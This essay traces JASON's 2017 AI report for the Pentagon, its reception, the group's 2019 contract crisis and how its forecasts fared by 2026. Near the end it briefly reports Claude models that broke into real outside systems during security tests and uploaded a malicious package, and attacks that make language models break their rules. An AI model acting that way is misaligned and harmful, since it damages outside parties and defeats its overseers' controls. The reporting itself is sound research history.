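Katja Grace and colleagues gathered better evidence by surveying AI researchers directly in 2016, but their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, came out in 2017, after JASON's report. Duettmann (2017) credited them with a significant effort to avoid known biases in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a workshop held that August. Participants' estimates of the time until AGI ran from zero to 80 years, with some of the zeros coming from people who counted civilisation as a superintelligence. Many participants put significant probability on less than 25 years, and the group did not dismiss five to ten.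 Most worked for organisations concerned with the risks of AI or other technologies, so they were hardly typical, but researchers from OpenAI and Google Brain also took part.

### Two meanings of "autonomy"

JASON thought DoD's vocabulary might be adding to public fears. "Autonomy" can mean freedom of will or action, which people have and an AGI would have. It can also mean the ability to respond to sensor data by following a set of rules, even if both are complicated, which is closer to "automatic". DoD uses "autonomous weapons" in this second sense, but the public may think it means weapons with a will of their own.

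The report's examples are a Navy drone that can land on an aircraft carrier, an unmanned ship that tracks submarines, and the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot. The robot can ask a person for a password and fire rubber bullets or live ammunition if the answer is wrong. JASON wrote that such machines were "not even a small step" towards autonomy in the AGI sense.

The Verge's *Scientists advising the US military say fears of an AI existential threat* raised the good objection that JASON's distinction seems trivial to someone standing in front of the gun, because a person has still handed responsibility to a machine. The distinction is useful for judging where research is heading, but it doesn't help much with deciding who is responsible for a shooting.

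### Findings and recommendations

JASON made 11 findings:

1. Most future DoD systems will depend on AI. To be a "smart buyer", DoD needs a strong programme of basic (6.1) research and staff who understand the field.
2. The boundary between AI and AGI keeps moving, and AGI is at most a small part of AI's importance to DoD.
3. Using AI to augment people is a key application, and closer to reality than AGI.
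4. Deep networks beat typical human performance on many tasks, including face recognition and speech understanding.
5. They depend on large labelled data sets, though other methods can replace the labels in special cases.
6. Deep networks are "winning the race", but large probabilistic models remain fruitful, especially for DoD, and some need much less data.
7. Hybrids of neural networks and other techniques show great promise.
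8. Ordinary commercial GPUs are good enough for training, while special chips could run trained networks more efficiently.
9. Deep networks are immature in the "ilities".
10. Increasingly, only large organisations can do the leading research.
11. Most AI models need retraining from time to time, and DoD's purchasing process has to allow for it.

Six recommendations follow from these:

1. **Track and fund the fastest-moving areas of AI**, including but not only deep learning. DoD will buy much of its AI from industry and needs people who can judge it.
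2. **Support a discipline of AI engineering**, with a focus on the ilities, because DoD can't rely on systems whose failures nobody can predict.
3. **Keep AGI research modest and give significant support to human augmentation.** AGI was moving slowly, and no part of the Third Offset Strategy depended on it.
4. **Label DoD's own large data sets and save operational data**, since a shortage of labelled data was holding deep learning back.
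5. **Provide central data and computing** for researchers inside and outside DoD, who otherwise could not compete with the large organisations.
6. **Look for uses of AI in small embedded devices**, and consider special chips for them. Such chips promised better efficiency than GPUs at running trained networks.

The advice is sensible, but it has no budgets or deadlines and is addressed to "DoD senior leadership" in general. That makes it hard to tell whether anyone followed it.

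### Trucks, targets and the last 20%

In a short chapter on military use, the Jasons took existing and near-term AI as given and considered what DoD could do with it. Some public worries about AI did not apply in this context. For example, the Jasons counted it as a benefit if a machine took over a soldier's job.

JASON's main warning was that a system that meets 80% of a need is a good start, and sometimes enough for a company, but many military uses need the other 20% too. The group imagined a convoy in which only the first truck has a driver and the others follow, using the driver's plans and all the trucks' sensors. This would work on a highway, but it could fail if a traffic light changes when half the convoy has gone through, or if the driver takes a wrong turn and every truck has to reverse. Someone also has to deal with flat tyres and refuelling.

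Target recognition was a more hopeful case. Engineers used to build careful models of each target, measure them and code the results by hand. With machine learning, they can collect pictures of targets and non-targets, train a model, and retrain it when new targets appear. DoD would benefit only if it could update its weapons' software often, which its older systems did not allow.

The Jasons also wanted AI systems to be tested differently. Developers usually hold back some of their data and measure how accurate the trained system is on it. That measure is misleading if the data do not represent the real world, and it weights all errors equally, though some are much worse than others. Commercial experience suggested that nobody could anticipate all the bad errors. JASON therefore wanted DoD to specify error rates in its requirements and to test systems outside the range of expected behaviour,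 where unknown weaknesses were likely.

The military chapter's account of self-driving cars conflicts with the rest of the report. According to the executive summary, deep learning has made these cars practical, and they are "limited less by technology than by policy". The chapter on deep learning repeats the point. But according to the military chapter, performance is only now becoming acceptable in benign environments, and self-driving military ground vehicles would take "at least a decade of challenging work". A self-driving car must tell new lane markings from old ones after construction, and cope with snow, careless children and windblown garbage cans.

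Military vehicles may be a harder problem than civilian ones, but the two passages still conflict, because the remark about benign environments concerns civilian cars. Perhaps different Jasons wrote them. The military chapter is more convincing because it describes actual problems, while the summary, which a busy official is more likely to read, only asserts that they are mostly solved.

### The Defense Science Board's version

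Seven months earlier, the Defense Science Board, DoD's formal advisory committee on science, had published its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), which covered much the same technology. The Pentagon's acquisition chief had asked the Board in November 2014 to identify the obstacles to using autonomy more widely in military operations. The Board's job was to get machines into service, while JASON's was to explain a technology and advise on basic research.

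The Board's panel had 57 members besides its two chairs. They included retired generals and admirals, former officials, and people from Boeing, Lockheed, Google, Amazon and IBM. Two came from MITRE, which manages JASON. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation briefed both the panel and the Jasons. Two researchers from military laboratories and research offices who also briefed the Jasons had been government advisers to the Board.

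The Board agreed with JASON that DoD could build valuable systems without solving general intelligence, but it defined autonomy differently. It called a system *automated* if it follows fixed rules without deviation, and *autonomous* if it can devise and choose among different courses of action to reach a goal, based on its understanding of the world, itself and the situation.

Neither of JASON's two meanings covers a machine like that, which does more than follow rules but doesn't set its own goals. The Board's definition is better for military purposes, because an officer may set the goal and still be surprised by how the machine pursues it.

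The Board devoted a chapter of its study to trust. Operators who trust a machine too much or too little will misuse it, so the Board wanted machines that can signal when they are operating outside the conditions they were designed for. It also wanted people to be able to step in, and machines to keep a comprehensible record of their reasoning. JASON's account of deep learning suggests that this record would be very hard to produce, because nobody can interpret a network's parameters. The Board noted that neural networks may reason very differently from people, but it didn't treat this as a reason to doubt that such records were possible.

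The Board made more proposals on testing than JASON did. It judged DoD's methods inadequate for software that learns, because such software keeps changing after the test. It proposed simulating thousands of cases, checking selected extreme ones in the real world, and continuing to test throughout a system's service. It also wanted "red teams", independent groups that think like an enemy, to attack the design at every stage. JASON envisaged engineers retraining a model from time to time, while the Board also expected machines to learn in the field.

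The greatest difference was in urgency. The Board thought autonomy had reached a "tipping point" and that DoD must take "immediate action" to use it faster and to counter enemies who used it. It made 26 recommendations, named the offices responsible for carrying them out, and gave a price for some. One recommendation was to spend $25 million a year on software that would produce a new air attack plan within an hour, when the main planning step alone took people 12 hours. Members whose companies sold such systems had an interest in faster adoption, but the Board's main reason, that commercial technology was reaching allies and enemies alike, was still a good one.

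### Release and reception

Steven Aftergood, who had been publishing JASON's reports for years, drew attention to this one on 11 January 2017 in the Secrecy News article *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success*. He quoted at length its warning about the "ilities", qualities such as reliability and maintainability. He also wrote that sentient machines were a long way off and might always remain fiction, a stronger claim than the Jasons had made.

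The headlines went further than the report. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* presented a remark about what most computer scientists thought as a prediction. The Verge's headline attributed the word "uninformed" to the Jasons themselves, although the article quoted the full sentence. Neither article mentioned the ilities, JASON's main warning.

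Motherboard asked for outside opinions. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, agreed that an existential threat was unlikely in the near term. He thought autonomous weapons were the urgent problem and wanted a treaty to prevent an arms race. Andrew Owen Martin, a technical analyst, agreed with JASON that the fears were overblown. He also called AGI impossible and said the idea was as misguided as digging a tunnel to the moon.

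A national security study for Harvard's Belfer Center was less reassuring. In August The Washington Times (2017) reported that the study said it was speculative but plausible that general AI posed "a potentially existential threat to humanity".

### What DoD did next

Over the next three years DoD took several steps that resemble JASON's advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) puts DoD's unclassified spending on AI at just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 and $927 million in fiscal year 2020. In April 2017 DoD started Project Maven, which used computer vision to search drone video for hostile activity, so that analysts would not have to watch it for hours. JASON favoured this sort of human augmentation, but the project began only three months after the report, which left very little time for the report to have led to it.

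In 2018 DoD set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), with a budget of $1.75 billion over six years. Other parts of DoD had to coordinate with it on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year. JASON had also wanted a central resource, but one that provided data and computers for researchers, while the JAIC's job was to get AI into use. DoD's 2018 AI strategy came from its research and engineering side, where the JASON study had also started. The full strategy is classified, so outsiders can't check whether it refers to JASON.

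In February 2020, the DoD adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" and "traceable" resemble JASON's "ilities", but the principles came from a different advisory group, the Defense Innovation Board.

The closest match is a study that Congress and the JAIC's director requested from RAND, a research organisation. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) summarise its 2019 findings in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*. DoD often lacked data, or had data that people could not trace, understand or combine. The JAIC lacked the authority and resources for its task. Existing testing methods could not ensure that AI systems would perform well and safely, especially where safety was critical. RAND wanted every AI project to include a budget for testing, and it expected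 most AI in weapon systems to be more than ten years from large-scale use.

DoD still had the problems with testing and data that JASON had described in 2017. But Tarraf and colleagues do not mention JASON in their summary, and RAND had conducted dozens of its own interviews. The Defense Science Board had called for better testing before JASON did, so similar advice is weak evidence of JASON's influence. A spokesperson told Motherboard that DoD reads all JASON reports and considers them carefully when deciding what to fund, but that doesn't show whether the 2017 report affected its decisions.

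## 2018 to 2026: the lost Pentagon contract and the report's forecasts tested

JASON nearly closed two years after it published its report on AI. DoD was holding a competition to choose a manager for the group's next umbrella contract, and expected to announce the result in mid-March 2019. It cancelled the competition on 28 March, two days before the old contract expired. An official who described these events to the Federation of American Scientists did not know the reason, and DoD's research and engineering office would not discuss it.

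### Losing the contract

*Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* (Hilton, 2019), DoD's letter to MITRE, said that the office now needed one study, on electronic warfare, so a contract for many studies no longer made economic sense. The letter also said that DoD would not renew the order that paid for JASON's management. A spokesperson told Defense News (2019) that this order would run out at the end of April. Mecklin (2019), in *Why did Defense end its contract with the legendary Jason group?*, quoted a report in Science that DoD had told MITRE to "close up shop by April 30". The letter contains no such instruction, and the order's end date probably explains the report.

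DoD also told Defense One (*The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*, 2019) that it had not terminated the contract. This was technically true, because DoD had let the contract expire, but other agencies could no longer order studies through it. The economic argument was also weak, because spending on JASON was very small by Pentagon standards, averaging $6.6 million a year according to Levinson's *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*.

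The cancellation became public on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing with Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear warheads. She praised JASON's work for her agency. On 3 May members of both parties and both houses wrote to the acting Secretary of Defense, warning that cancellation "could damage our national security" and asking for a permanent home for the group (Aftergood, 2019, *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*).

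Some former officials were less alarmed. Loren DeJonge Schulman, who had worked at the Pentagon, told Defense News that someone should find out who had used JASON's work and whether it had been useful. JASON could not easily answer those questions, because it doesn't track what happens to its reports. A former intelligence official had come across one JASON study in more than a decade and thought its findings "didn't really represent reality", though one study is a tiny sample.

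NNSA stepped in at the end of April. In June it awarded MITRE a $5 million, eight-month contract for three studies, on cybersecurity, the detection of high-altitude nuclear explosions, and the ageing of plutonium pits, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). The contract, which only NNSA could use, lasted much longer than planned. Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support* lists $12 million in spending and an end date of March 2021.

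In the defence act signed on 20 December 2019, Congress ordered DoD to resume consulting JASON "on an ongoing basis", including on ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats", as quoted by FAS. DoD extended the old contract in January 2020 but requested no money for JASON in its next budget, so the House added $3 million. In early 2021 MITRE, the only bidder, won a new contract worth up to $47 million. DoD's announcement, carried by Defense Daily, placed the contract under the acquisition office rather than the research office that had dropped the group.

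### JASON since the rescue

JASON kept working for civilian agencies throughout. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research, had asked it how to protect university science from foreign governments, chiefly China's, without shutting out foreign scientists. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security*, released in December 2019, found that the problem was real but nobody knew its scale. It opposed new controls on unclassified basic research and wanted NSF and universities to treat a failure to disclose foreign ties as a breach of research integrity instead. NSF appointed its first head of research security in March 2020 and later commissioned more JASON studies on the subject. After one of them, in 2024, NSF introduced a security review for sensitive projects, beginning with quantum research. The effect of JASON's advice is unusually easy to see because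 NSF published its responses.

JASON was still active in 2026. Its report *Plutonium Aging* (2026) is dated 25 March. The government released a version in July with the whole text blacked out, then released the text in August after environmental groups pressed for it. Fretwell (2026), in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released*, wrote that JASON found the plutonium pits beginning to age but still adequate, and advised continuing with plans to make new ones. Opponents of the new factories quoted the finding about the pits' condition, but NNSA interpreted the study differently.

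A DoD order worth up to $7 million covers JASON's management until 28 February 2027 (HigherGov, 2026), but the umbrella contract was due to expire on 27 August 2026. In May, DoD began looking for a manager for the next umbrella contract (HigherGov, *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*). According to DoD's notice, JASON has about 70 members, roughly twice Finkbeiner's count in 2011. It isn't clear whether DoD has awarded the new contract, or to whom. In 2026, DoD merged the Defense Science Board, whose members it appointed, into a new board.

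### Predicting the next word

The biggest mistake in JASON's 2017 report was its statement that the techniques behind the AI boom "may impact AGI only modestly". Large language models came out of the same deep learning, and a single model can now write software, translate, solve mathematical problems and discuss photographs. People disagree about whether to call that general intelligence, but the effect has not been modest. JASON had also told Stephen Welby's office that AI was advancing "in a domain specific manner", which was a fair description of 2016 but stopped being true within about four years.

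The report even described the training method. A recurrent neural network reads a sentence one word at a time, keeps a running summary of it, and learns to predict the next word at each step. JASON noted that the summary could then help translate the sentence or answer questions about it.

This passage comes from a discussion of what to do when labelled data are scarce. But text doesn't need separate labels, because each word serves as the label for the words before it. JASON made the same point about autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, for which "any dataset is a labeled data set". It didn't apply the point to text, and its list of substitutes for labelled data leaves out next-word prediction.

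The Jasons could have known some of this in 2016. That February, Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google reported in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* that they had cut a standard measure of a network's uncertainty about the next word from 51.3 to 30.0, so the method was clearly improving fast.

The Jasons also could not have known about the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Attention Is All You Need*, by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, introduced it in June 2017. A recurrent network has to take words in order, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which suits GPUs much better. Nobody had yet shown that a network trained only to predict text would pick up many other skills. OpenAI showed this in 2020 with GPT-3, which carried out new tasks when given a few examples in its instructions. The Jasons could reasonably have been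 less confident, but I doubt that any committee in 2016 would have predicted GPT-3.

JASON's caveat proved more accurate than its forecast. JASON had said that a large enough data set might let deep learning discuss whether a passer-by in a photograph would tip a street musician. Public models have been able to discuss such photographs since 2023.

### Operations and chips

JASON estimated that training a network took 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, which is 100,000 times JASON's highest figure. A GPU running at JASON's figure of 10¹³ operations a second would need about 317,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

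The 2017 figures described current practice and were not a forecast, but JASON did treat computing power as a tight limit. Doubling both the size of the network and the amount of data quadruples the computation, so researchers who wanted to finish training within two weeks needed hardware four times as fast. Companies got around this limit by buying far more chips and training for longer. The report included evidence that using more chips could work, since the Chinese company Baidu had reported that training speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 128.

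*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) provided the missing reason to spend the money. It showed that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, training data and computing power grow. JASON had written that the same three things "must all improve together", but had no formula for how much improvement to expect. JASON correctly predicted that leading research would increasingly be done by large organisations.

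Operations are also an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan wrote in 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent growth in capabilities.

JASON was mostly right about chips. It expected GPUs to close nearly all of the gap with specialised chips for training, and in 2017 Nvidia began building units for matrix multiplication into its GPUs. The exception is Google, which trains its Gemini models on its own specialised chips. In 2016 Google had disclosed almost nothing about the first of these except that it was ten times as efficient as an unnamed alternative. JASON also expected special chips for running networks to spread to small devices, and Apple put a neural network processor in the iPhone in 2017. JASON had seen evidence that 16-bit numbers were precise enough for training, and using them became normal practice.

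### Long-term goals

JASON thought an AGI would be able to sustain long-term goals. It quoted the AI100 panel, which considered machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" unlikely in the near future.

The closest modern measurement comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

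METR's results don't refute the AI100 panel, because these models pursue goals that people give them. But the results show that JASON's two meanings of "autonomy" left out the important case, a model that chooses its own steps through a day-long task. Such a model does much more than follow rules, and the Defense Science Board's 2016 definition of an autonomous system already covered it.

Congress has moved away from JASON's advice to keep AGI a modest concern. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 ordered DoD to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee whose work includes AGI.

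### "At best uninformed"

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on back-propagation, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote a textbook that JASON had relied on to explain deep learning. These signatories were well informed about AI, though they may be wrong about the risk.

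Katja Grace and colleagues, whose 2016 survey came out too late for JASON's report, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer to the main question was 5%. The answers are guesses about something without precedent, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. They are therefore weak evidence of the risk, though good evidence of what researchers think.

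Many experts still think the danger is exaggerated. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover.

JASON's reason for dismissing the fears no longer holds, though. It said that they did "not align with the most rapidly advancing current research directions" and came from predictions about one small field. The systems that now worry Hinton and Bengio come from the fastest-moving part of AI. The Jasons couldn't have foreseen that, but they could have asked for a survey, and they had heard from Stuart Russell, who took the risk seriously.

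### The ilities and hybrids

JASON's warning about reliability has held up best. More than a decade of research since the panda picture has reduced the problem of adversarial examples without solving it. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best network was right about 74% of the time on a standard set of small photographs that an attacker had altered. Carefully chosen text can similarly make language models break their rules. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

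Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

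No enemy had tampered with the models' input, so better defences against adversarial examples would not have helped. The people running the tests were also at fault. Still, JASON had this sort of failure in mind when it asked DoD to test systems outside the boundary of expected behaviour. The Jasons had not considered that such tests can do damage if the system escapes them.

Hybrid systems have been a partial success. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combines a neural network that proposes steps in a proof with Lean, a conventional program that checks the steps and rejects wrong proofs. This is very close to JASON's idea of ordinary software supervising a network. But it works because mathematics has exact rules for what counts as correct, and few military tasks have such rules.

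Adding a conventional component such as search to a neural network doesn't guarantee reliability. KataGo, a Go program, combines the two, as AlphaGo did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. The opponent played Go badly but won by creating positions in which KataGo made serious mistakes, and strong human players learned to use the same strategy. KataGo's search explored moves quickly, but it relied on the network to evaluate positions and so had the same weakness.

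### Self-driving vehicles

The 2017 report gave two incompatible accounts of self-driving cars, and the pessimistic one was right. The summary gave the optimistic one, that policy was holding the cars back more than technology. Arizona is a good test of that claim because its governor had invited companies to test there in 2015 and the state imposed few rules. Even so, Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix until October 2020. By the end of 2025 it served the public in only a handful of American cities.

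Policy did stop one company, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. California suspended its driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked in front of it. The regulators were reacting to a technical failure in the kind of rare situation that JASON had warned about in its military chapter, so the Jasons already had the evidence for the pessimistic account in 2016.
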